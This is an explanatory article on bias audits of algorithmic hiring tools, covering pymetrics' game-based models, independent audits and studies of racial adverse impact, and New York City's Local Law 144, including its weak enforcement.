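Applicants play 12 or 16 games that are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning. In one, they pop balloons to gauge their appetite for risk. Nobody wins or loses. The software turns each person's play into a list of numbers. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined a version that used 64 numbers. According to the paper, pymetrics built a separate model for each job.

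1. The employer chooses at least 50 people who already do the job well, with help from a pymetrics analyst, and has them play the games.
2. pymetrics draws a comparison group from its database of past players, to stand in for the people who might apply.
3. A data scientist trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, to tell the employees from the comparison group by their play.
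4. The data scientist runs the classifier on a third set of people, the "bias group". It usually has more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex, in equal numbers from each group. The software divides the pass rate of the lowest-passing group by that of the highest, and searches for a combination of game features that predicts well and keeps this ratio above 0.8.
5. If no model is both accurate and fair enough, the analyst asks the employer to reconsider which employees count as good examples. If that fails too, pymetrics releases nothing.
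6. Applicants play the games, and the model gives each a score between 0 and 1. At 0.5 or above the result is "recommend", and below that "do not recommend". Some employers split the first category into finer grades.

A high score means that an applicant plays like the employees the employer picked. In the one model for which Wilson and colleagues had all the data, a randomly chosen employee outscored a randomly chosen comparison player about 72% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. This figure doesn't measure how well anyone would do the job.

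The fourth step is needed because some habits of play may be more common in one group, even though the classifier never receives an applicant's race or sex. When a model fails that step, pymetrics changes the model for everybody and keeps the same cut-off for each group, as American law requires.

### The audit that pymetrics paid for

In March 2020 Northeastern University signed a contract with pymetrics for an audit led by Christo Wilson, a computer scientist there. Pymetrics paid the university $104,465. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the results, but the company could see a report 30 days before publication, start fixing any problems, and have the report mention the fixes. Wilson agreed not to work for a competitor, and published the contract and budget on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*.

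The auditors worried that charging a fee would cast doubt on their independence, but also that a free audit would set a precedent that only well-funded people could follow. They settled on a grant to the university, paid in full before they delivered their findings.

pymetrics gave them its source code, its internal manuals and eight "notebooks", the working files in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and one came with all the data behind it. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned.

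The outside researchers found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, and that it did not use demographic data for training. They then tried to cheat by posing as a dishonest client and feeding the software fabricated groups of employees, such as one with white men heavily over-represented. The software either found a model that still met the limit or found none and stopped.

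The human part of the process was less secure, because the software did not prevent a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against carelessness or malice.

The auditors looked most closely at missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median value for all players. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, showed that Black players had more gaps than others. Racial groups also played differently. When they were compared in pairs on each of the 64 features, between 18% and 33% of the comparisons differed significantly, depending on the statistical test. Filling everyone's gaps with the same number could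 therefore misrepresent some groups. The auditors tried six other methods of filling the gaps, and the company's model still met the four-fifths rule, even with a cut-off that only the top fifth of players would pass.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", but they had excluded many questions from it. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. They did not examine combinations of race and sex, models that pymetrics customised for particular clients, or whether the games were related to job performance. pymetrics had been interested in looking at combinations, but it might have been sued for choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not set. The auditors also left out the company's yearly re-testing of models on real applicants, an omission that mattered later.

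Four of the published article's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The article says they contributed to the background and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results, and the Northeastern team wrote the full report alone.

The Northeastern audit was thorough by industry standards. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) compared it with HireVue's audits and with those of Humanly, which had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language. All three companies called the result an AI audit. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, cited the Northeastern audit as an example of accountability "done well", but noted that the auditors' only available sanction was to publish their findings.

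### The same limit, one job at a time

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants.

The team first pooled the results for all positions. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had reported similar results.

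But the federal guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide the results for each one. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs.

| | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

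Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and with these numbers each gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.8). The pooled selection rates are exactly equal, even though group A applicants were at a disadvantage for the first job.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios again for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and a z-test found the gap significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 met both conditions, or 10.62%. These were busy positions. They received 25.87% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted, almost 40,000, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same authors, gives 26% as a share of applicants, but it is the share of applications.)

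Of 883 positions, 47 (5.32%) showed adverse impact against Asian applicants. Those positions received about 115,000 applications from Asian applicants, or 14.74% of all applications from that group, and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one of them.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, or about 29 in every 100. For Asian applicants the figure is 29,320, about 25 in every 100. Differences between men and women were much rarer, with adverse impact on women in 1.75% of positions. The results are worse when race and sex are combined, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to do. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with the most successful combination of race and sex.

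Testing hundreds of positions creates a statistical problem. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would make dozens of gaps look significant. The researchers dealt with this through the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which works on p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The method ranks the $m$ positions from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which

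$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts that position and all those ranked before it. With 772 positions, the hundredth in the ranking would need a p-value of about 0.0065 or less, instead of 0.05. On average, no more than 5% of the gaps that the method accepts should be flukes.

The figures of 82 and 47 positions are the corrected ones. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) show adverse impact on Black applicants and 75 (8.5%) show it on Asian applicants. The researchers point out that the uncorrected numbers may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer whose figures look bad.

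In an interview with Smith (2026), published as *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the authors, described a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said this was roughly what they had found. But the published counts show only four positions with adverse impact on White applicants, so there were few strong reversals to cancel out the gaps against Black applicants. Dilution by jobs with little or no gap probably explains more. If nine jobs recommend 60% of both groups, and a tenth recommends 60% of one and 30% of the other, the tenth has a ratio of 0.5. With equal numbers of applicants throughout, the pooled ratio is 0.95.

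Pooling can also show a disparity when no single job has one. Suppose 80% of applicants from each group are recommended for one job and 40% for another. If group A sends 100 applications to the first job and 300 to the second, and group B sends 300 to the first and 100 to the second, the pooled rates are 50% for A and 70% for B, a ratio of 0.71.

### How a model can pass the test and fail in use

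pymetrics tested every model before release, yet many positions fell below its own limit. Wilson and colleagues had identified a likely reason in 2020. The bias group consisted of past players from many jobs and countries who had chosen to answer a demographic survey, and they may not have resembled the applicants for a particular job.

Suppose a model favours fast play, and younger people play faster. Groups A and B have the same mix of ages in the database, so the model passes with a ratio of 1. If most of group A's applicants for a particular job are in their fifties, and most of group B's have just graduated, the same model will recommend far fewer people from group A, even though the code is working correctly. pymetrics also seems to have used the bias group both to guide its search for a fair model and to judge the result. This would tend to make the chosen model look fairer than it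 is, though with 10,000 people the effect may be small.

The company told the auditors that it dealt with this problem by re-testing models on real applicants and replacing any that failed. The auditors called this a reasonable safeguard but did not check that the company did it. Their full report quotes the company's internal instructions for adverse impact testing, which are to test one position and location at a time. If the company followed those instructions on real applicants, it should have flagged many of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues found six years later. The published evidence does not show whether pymetrics flagged them or replaced the models.

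Later audits did not settle the matter either, because they pooled the data. New York City requires yearly bias audits of such tools, and in June 2023 the auditing firm BABL AI published its results for pymetrics in *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023). pymetrics ran the calculations on its 2022 applicants, and BABL AI checked them. The ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall opinion was "PASS". The records that the 2026 team used also cover 2022.

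| | pymetrics' test before release | BABL AI's audit | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Racial groups and sexes, taken separately | Racial groups, sexes and combinations | Racial groups, sexes and combinations |
| What is measured? | Share of each group that would pass | Share scoring 50 or more out of 100 | Share that the model recommends |
| Over which decisions? | Simulated ones about past players, for one model | Real ones from 2022, pooled across employers | Real ones from 2018 to 2022, for each position |
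| Against what threshold? | 0.8 | 0.8, unless pymetrics justified the gap | 0.8, plus statistical significance |
| Who is responsible? | pymetrics, by its own undertaking | pymetrics, for the figures and the testing | Nobody, since this was research |
| What follows a failure? | pymetrics does not release the model | A failed audit | Publicity |

BABL AI was careful to say that it had not certified the product as free of bias. pymetrics was less careful in its leaflet for applicants, *Understanding Your Assessment*, where it says of the yearly audit, "This ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant."

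None of this explains why the groups scored differently. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. She mentioned a friend's remark that risk looks very different to someone at the poverty line, which would affect how that person plays the balloon game. She added that the models learn from each employer's existing staff, who are probably not very diverse. The differences in play that the auditors measured in 2020 fit the idea that play can stand in for race, but both explanations are conjectures, and the researchers say they have no causal evidence.

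### Rejected everywhere

The 2026 team had set out to study a different concern, that when many employers rely on one vendor, a person its software scores poorly may have no chance at any of them. Researchers call this dependence on a single source of decisions "algorithmic monoculture". They use "systemic rejection" to mean that a person is rejected from every position they applied to.

pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so somebody who applied to three of its clients within a year usually played only once. Most clients had different models, but all the models used the same game results. In 42 cases employers shared a model, so an applicant to both would have received identical scores, though few people applied to both.

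Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. As a rough comparison, if each application had a separate 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in these records, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and about one in 6,000 from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more accurate comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications. However, 84% of applicants applied just once, and only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people.

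To see whether this happens without a shared vendor, the team re-analysed an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants who heard back from no company was about the same as expected by chance.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists deliberately made their invented applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary. A real applicant with poor results might be rejected everywhere even if every employer designed its own test. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about repeated rejection. To isolate the effect of the shared vendor, a study would have to follow the same real people through several unrelated systems.

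A simulation partly answers the objection. The team asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with every model it could still run, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models, so by the vendor's own standard nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job. The team then limited each person to models connected, through shared applicants, to the ones they had actually faced. People needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

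The four-fifths rule does not detect this kind of harm. The people whom every employer rejects may come from all groups in equal proportion, and each employer would see nothing unusual in its own figures.

### How much weight the findings can bear

About 60% of applicants did not give their race, in part because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. As a result, more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total number of affected positions and people, which is probably right. The percentages could be too high or too low, since the positions and people without data may differ from the rest.

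Only about a third of the applicants who named a country named the United States, and the most common city in the records is London. US law would not cover some of these positions, so the 10.62% describes how the models behaved under a US standard and is not a count of possible violations. Bana raised the same point about the earlier research, some of which included overseas positions.

The records also end at the recommendation, so the researchers could not see whom employers interviewed or hired. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and no employer could read them all. That assumption is plausible, but employers used the scores in different ways.

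Neither team tested whether the games predict performance at work. This matters legally because an employer may defend a disparity by showing that its test is job-related. pymetrics had shown the 2020 auditors a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and they urged it to publish the results. An applicant might defeat such a defence by showing that a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well, but the 2026 team could not tell whether this was so. The Stanford HAI summary says that the system "discriminated" against applicants, which goes further than the article, where adverse impact is presented as grounds for an investigation.

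Finally, the findings concern one vendor's games. Software that reads résumés may behave quite differently.

### What a voluntary test is worth

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. According to *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*, the radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics before its deadline. Neither company seems to have answered the study publicly. The agreement with the researchers gave pymetrics 30 days to review the researchers' article and the right to have any corrective steps described in it, and the article describes none.

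Pymetrics let outsiders read its code, published its bias-testing tool for anyone to use, and handed over four years of records under an agreement that did not let it block unwelcome results. Bana had expected the company's models to be an example of best practice. Vendors that shared nothing have not been studied this way, and their products may be better or much worse, so it would be unfair to conclude that pymetrics was worse than its competitors.

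Pymetrics' commitment to a ratio of 0.8 was also useful because it let Bommasani and colleagues show where the models fell short. Nobody could have done this with HireVue's general principles. The pre-release test probably helped too, because it blocked models that failed even on the database, though nobody has published how many.

Pymetrics also chose whom to test the models on, whether to pool the results, and what to publish. Each choice was defensible. A company can't test a model on real applicants before it has any, and a single job may attract too few people from some groups for a reliable ratio. Together, the choices let pymetrics report a ratio of about 0.9 while a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to jobs where the ratio was below 0.8. This differs from the safety tests that new cars undergo before anyone drives them, to which pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit in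 a brochure. A carmaker doesn't average its crash results across all its models, and in most countries it doesn't set the test.

Employers who bought the product had little reason to look further, because people who read that a product has passed an audit tend to take the finding at face value, as Bana said. She advises employers to check who their software screens out for each position, and to let a random selection of applicants through regardless of score to see how they fare. That would also begin to show whether the games predict anything. Employers would have to hold some extra interviews, and the vendor's promise did not oblige them to do so. Nor did it give applicants anything they could enforce. A Black applicant to one of the 82 positions would have had to sue under ordinary discrimination law, without access to the figures.

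Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study will make vendors less willing to share data or collect information on race. Companies face very little risk if they keep their records closed, but opening them could lead to headlines about bias. The researchers recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does with the largest online platforms. Other researchers cannot easily check this study for now, because the agreement barred the team from sharing the records without the company's consent and required it to delete them when its access ended on December 31, 2025.

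## New York City's compulsory bias audits

BABL AI's figures for pymetrics are public because of New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021. The law forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after two postponements and three versions of the detailed rules. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously made bias audits of commercial hiring tools compulsory.

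The law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum for them, and it largely leaves employers to decide whether it covers their software. Most of the law's problems come from this combination.

### Which tools count

The statute covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

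Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring program to decide whom to interview. The first counts the score for 40% of the decision, and experience and a recruiter's opinion for 30% each. It needs an audit because the score has the most weight. The second counts all three equally, so it does not need an audit, even if the program ranks the same people in the same order. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and a recruiter who looks at the score along with everything else may never have assigned any.

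The law covers tools that only decide who gets an interview, even if a person makes the final hiring choice. It excludes software that only transcribes or translates, and formulas in which people chose all the inputs and weights. It also applies only to people who have applied for a specific job, so an employer may use software to search a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Are You Compliant with NYC's New Rules for Using AI* (2023). The job must be in the city or, if it is fully remote, belong to an office there.

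The narrow scope was deliberate. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules for their paper *Auditing Work*. Civil society groups often asked the agency to drop the "substantially assist" test, predicting that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the agency kept it. Industry did not get everything it wanted, however, as the agency widened its definition of machine learning in the final version.

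### What employers must do

The duties apply to the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. Vendors have none, mainly because most of them are outside the city's jurisdiction. A vendor may commission an audit and offer it to customers, but the customer remains responsible.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit, or a link to it, in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer does not have to send the summary to the agency, and the agency keeps no public collection of summaries.

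At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice can be an email, a line in the job advertisement or a general statement on the company's website. It must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if there is one. The rule does not require employers to offer an alternative, so some summaries of the law overstate it by calling this a right to opt out.

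The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to give notice. The law's text does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

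The rule bars anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool from auditing it. It also bars anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The auditor's fee evidently does not count as such an interest, since clients choose and pay their own auditors. The limits on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, so an auditor can sell the same client other services before and after it.

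Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found little agreement on what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried them out, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified other people's audits. Two interviewees noted that American law forbids financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit. Others thought working closely with clients improved audits because it led the clients to keep better data. The researchers also learned that some employers had assigned early audits to another department of the same company, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's ban on an employment relationship between auditor and employer.

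Even a fully independent auditor has a lot of discretion. The city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect beyond the required figures and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules also don't settle whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. Some auditors publish only the tables, while others do much more than the law requires. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) add a review of the company's governance and an assessment of risks to the statistical test.

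Getting data was also a problem, because the employer has the legal duty but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues of having to be "aggressive" with vendors to get it. Another had a client with no records of applicants' sex; the client assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. The city prohibits audits based on guessed demographic data, but auditors said the practice continued, often with guesses based on names.

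### The calculation

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, a résumé screener selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups and for the 14 combinations of race or ethnicity and sex.

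The example contains a mistake that the city seems to have missed before adopting it. One table gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. But in the table of combined categories, the tool selects 172 of 395 Hispanic applicants, which is 44%, so the ratio should be 0.84.

Many tools score each applicant and let the employer choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score for the whole sample, then calculates the share of each group that scores above it, which the rule calls the scoring rate. The table shows some of the groups from the city's example, a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

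| Group | Applicants | Number above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 28 | 18 | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| Black | 32 | 16 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 10 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 12 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 12 | 6 | 50.0% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 7 | 35.0% | 0.47 |
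| Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The disparity here is larger when sex and race are combined. Women as a whole have an impact ratio just above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, and Asian applicants have a ratio of 0.65, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Local Law 144 requires audits to include these combined categories, which the 2020 audit of pymetrics left out.

Small groups can distort the ratios, because every group's rate is compared with the highest group's rate. The city's sample also includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. Their 75% rate ties with Hispanic men's for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of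 the data, but these four men make up 2.4%. The rule does not require a z-test or any other check on whether a gap could be due to chance.

The median causes a different problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and they are all men, no woman gets an interview. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each ignores most of the distribution of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they were criticising a test their own firm would carry out.

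### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity. It does not cover age, disability, pregnancy or religion, although other laws forbid discrimination on these grounds. An audit of HireVue's interviews under this law would not show how deaf applicants such as D.K. fare in them.

The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. In the city's "culture fit" example, an auditor could complete all the required tables without asking what culture fit is or whether people who have it do better work. Local Law 144 uses the ratio from disparate impact law but does not require the employer to justify a disparity.

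JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the agency's guidance confirms employers need not act on an audit's result, even a bad one. An employer with the figures in the table could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be violating Title VII or the city's separate human rights law, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not enforce either one.

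### Whose data the audit uses

Under the rule, an audit must normally use historical data from real use of the tool, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling makes sense because a company that hires 30 people a year may never have enough applicants from each group for a meaningful ratio, and a new user has no data of its own.

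However, the rule sets no minimum for an employer's share of the pool. A company that supplies 200 records to a pool of 100,000 gets an audit based almost entirely on records from other companies, which may use different cut-offs for different jobs. The study of pymetrics found that pooled figures can hide disparities in individual jobs.

If there are not enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which means any data that are not historical. The summary must explain where the test data came from. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that some auditors had invented applicants and given them randomly generated scores. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. It is unclear what either approach could reveal about how a tool affects real people.

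### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for what a job seeker would find on the websites of 391 employers and in their profiles on two job sites. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates or ran large internship programmes, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

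The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. Only 11 employers had published both. The students often had trouble telling an audit from the diversity statements, privacy policies and pay reports around it. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email.

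The rate of compliance with the audit requirement could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how many of the 267 employers used tools that fall under the law. It was 100% if only the 14 employers that published audits used such tools, and 5% if all 267 did. The figures therefore do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or lawfully decided that it did not apply.

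The researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may use no automated hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but be withholding it to avoid legal risk. It may have sent notices directly to applicants, or posted the documents where they are hard to find. Only some of these are violations. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

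### What the published audits contain

By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit among them. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which has brought complaints against HireVue and other vendors, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

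Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine such ratios among 386, or 2.3%. The results differ partly because the 53% is a share of audits, not of individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. The later sample was also much larger. All of its low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

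Missing data make the ratios less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several of them these people far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ known applicants from a group, and another $x$ applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be as low or as high as

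$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of 50 more applicants is unknown. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them, the ratio would be 1.27. Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing people are very unlikely to belong to a single group. When the researchers assumed that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

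The audits also had simpler problems. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides by the highest rate. In 86%, the researchers could not find the date the employer had started using the tool, although the law requires it. They also found identical results in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include some of the same analyses. The rule on pooled data may allow this, but a reader could not tell how much any one company's applicants had contributed.

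### The Comptroller's findings

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The agency checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducted the HireVue audits with the identical results. The 17 are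 not proven breaches, and several may belong to one company. But the agency had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so the review covered companies that had at least tried to comply and left out employers that had published nothing.

The Comptroller blamed the agency's methods. Agency staff had not followed their enforcement workbook when they judged potential violations, or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

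The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few, but the low number is poor evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the right agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the score had. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency has this power and rarely uses it.

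Several of the report's 13 recommendations were about recording complaints properly, directing them to the right staff and telling the public how to make them. Others were for the agency to use the technology office's expertise, to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools, and to look for violations itself, for example by following up on federal discrimination cases.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had concentrated on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more thoroughly and check whether employers renewed them each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller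 had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises, because an employer that publishes nothing is the least likely to attract a complaint.

### What changed in 2026

The 2023 rules appear to still be in force, as the agency's page for them, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, shows no amendment. The final rules the agency issued on June 23, 2026 concerned sick and safe leave, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A new city law, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144.

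There are few public signs of tougher enforcement. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. The agency's commissioner, Samuel Levine, has since set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

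A change in state law may turn out to be more important. New York State has amended its human rights law to expressly prohibit neutral employment practices that have a discriminatory impact, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in its *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026). Courts had already allowed such claims, but the amendment gives applicants a clear basis for them in state law while the federal government is retreating from disparate impact. A published ratio below 0.8 could be useful evidence for such a claim.

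### A public record, and a reason to stay out of it

An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was "the first pancake", which is always pretty awful but has to come before the others. The comparison has some merit. Before 2023, outsiders could learn about a hiring tool's results only if the vendor chose to share them, as HireVue and pymetrics did to different degrees. Because the audit documents were public, researchers could compare 116 audits and find the made-up data, the impossible ratios and the identical results. Auditors also reported that some clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss them internally for the first time.

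Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers have responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether. Whether that helps applicants depends on what replaces the software, since human recruiters can also be biased and the law does not require audits of them.

The main criticism is that the law gives an employer with a bad result a good reason to hide it. The employer can publish the ratio and give evidence to anyone who wants to sue, keep the audit private and risk a fine that may never come, or reduce the weight of the score until the law no longer applies, which is legal and costs little. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. The case they cite is not a strong example, because the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled it for $365,000, less than the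 theoretical maximum fine for a year. But an employer would face that maximum only if someone noticed the missing audit and the agency pursued it for 365 days.

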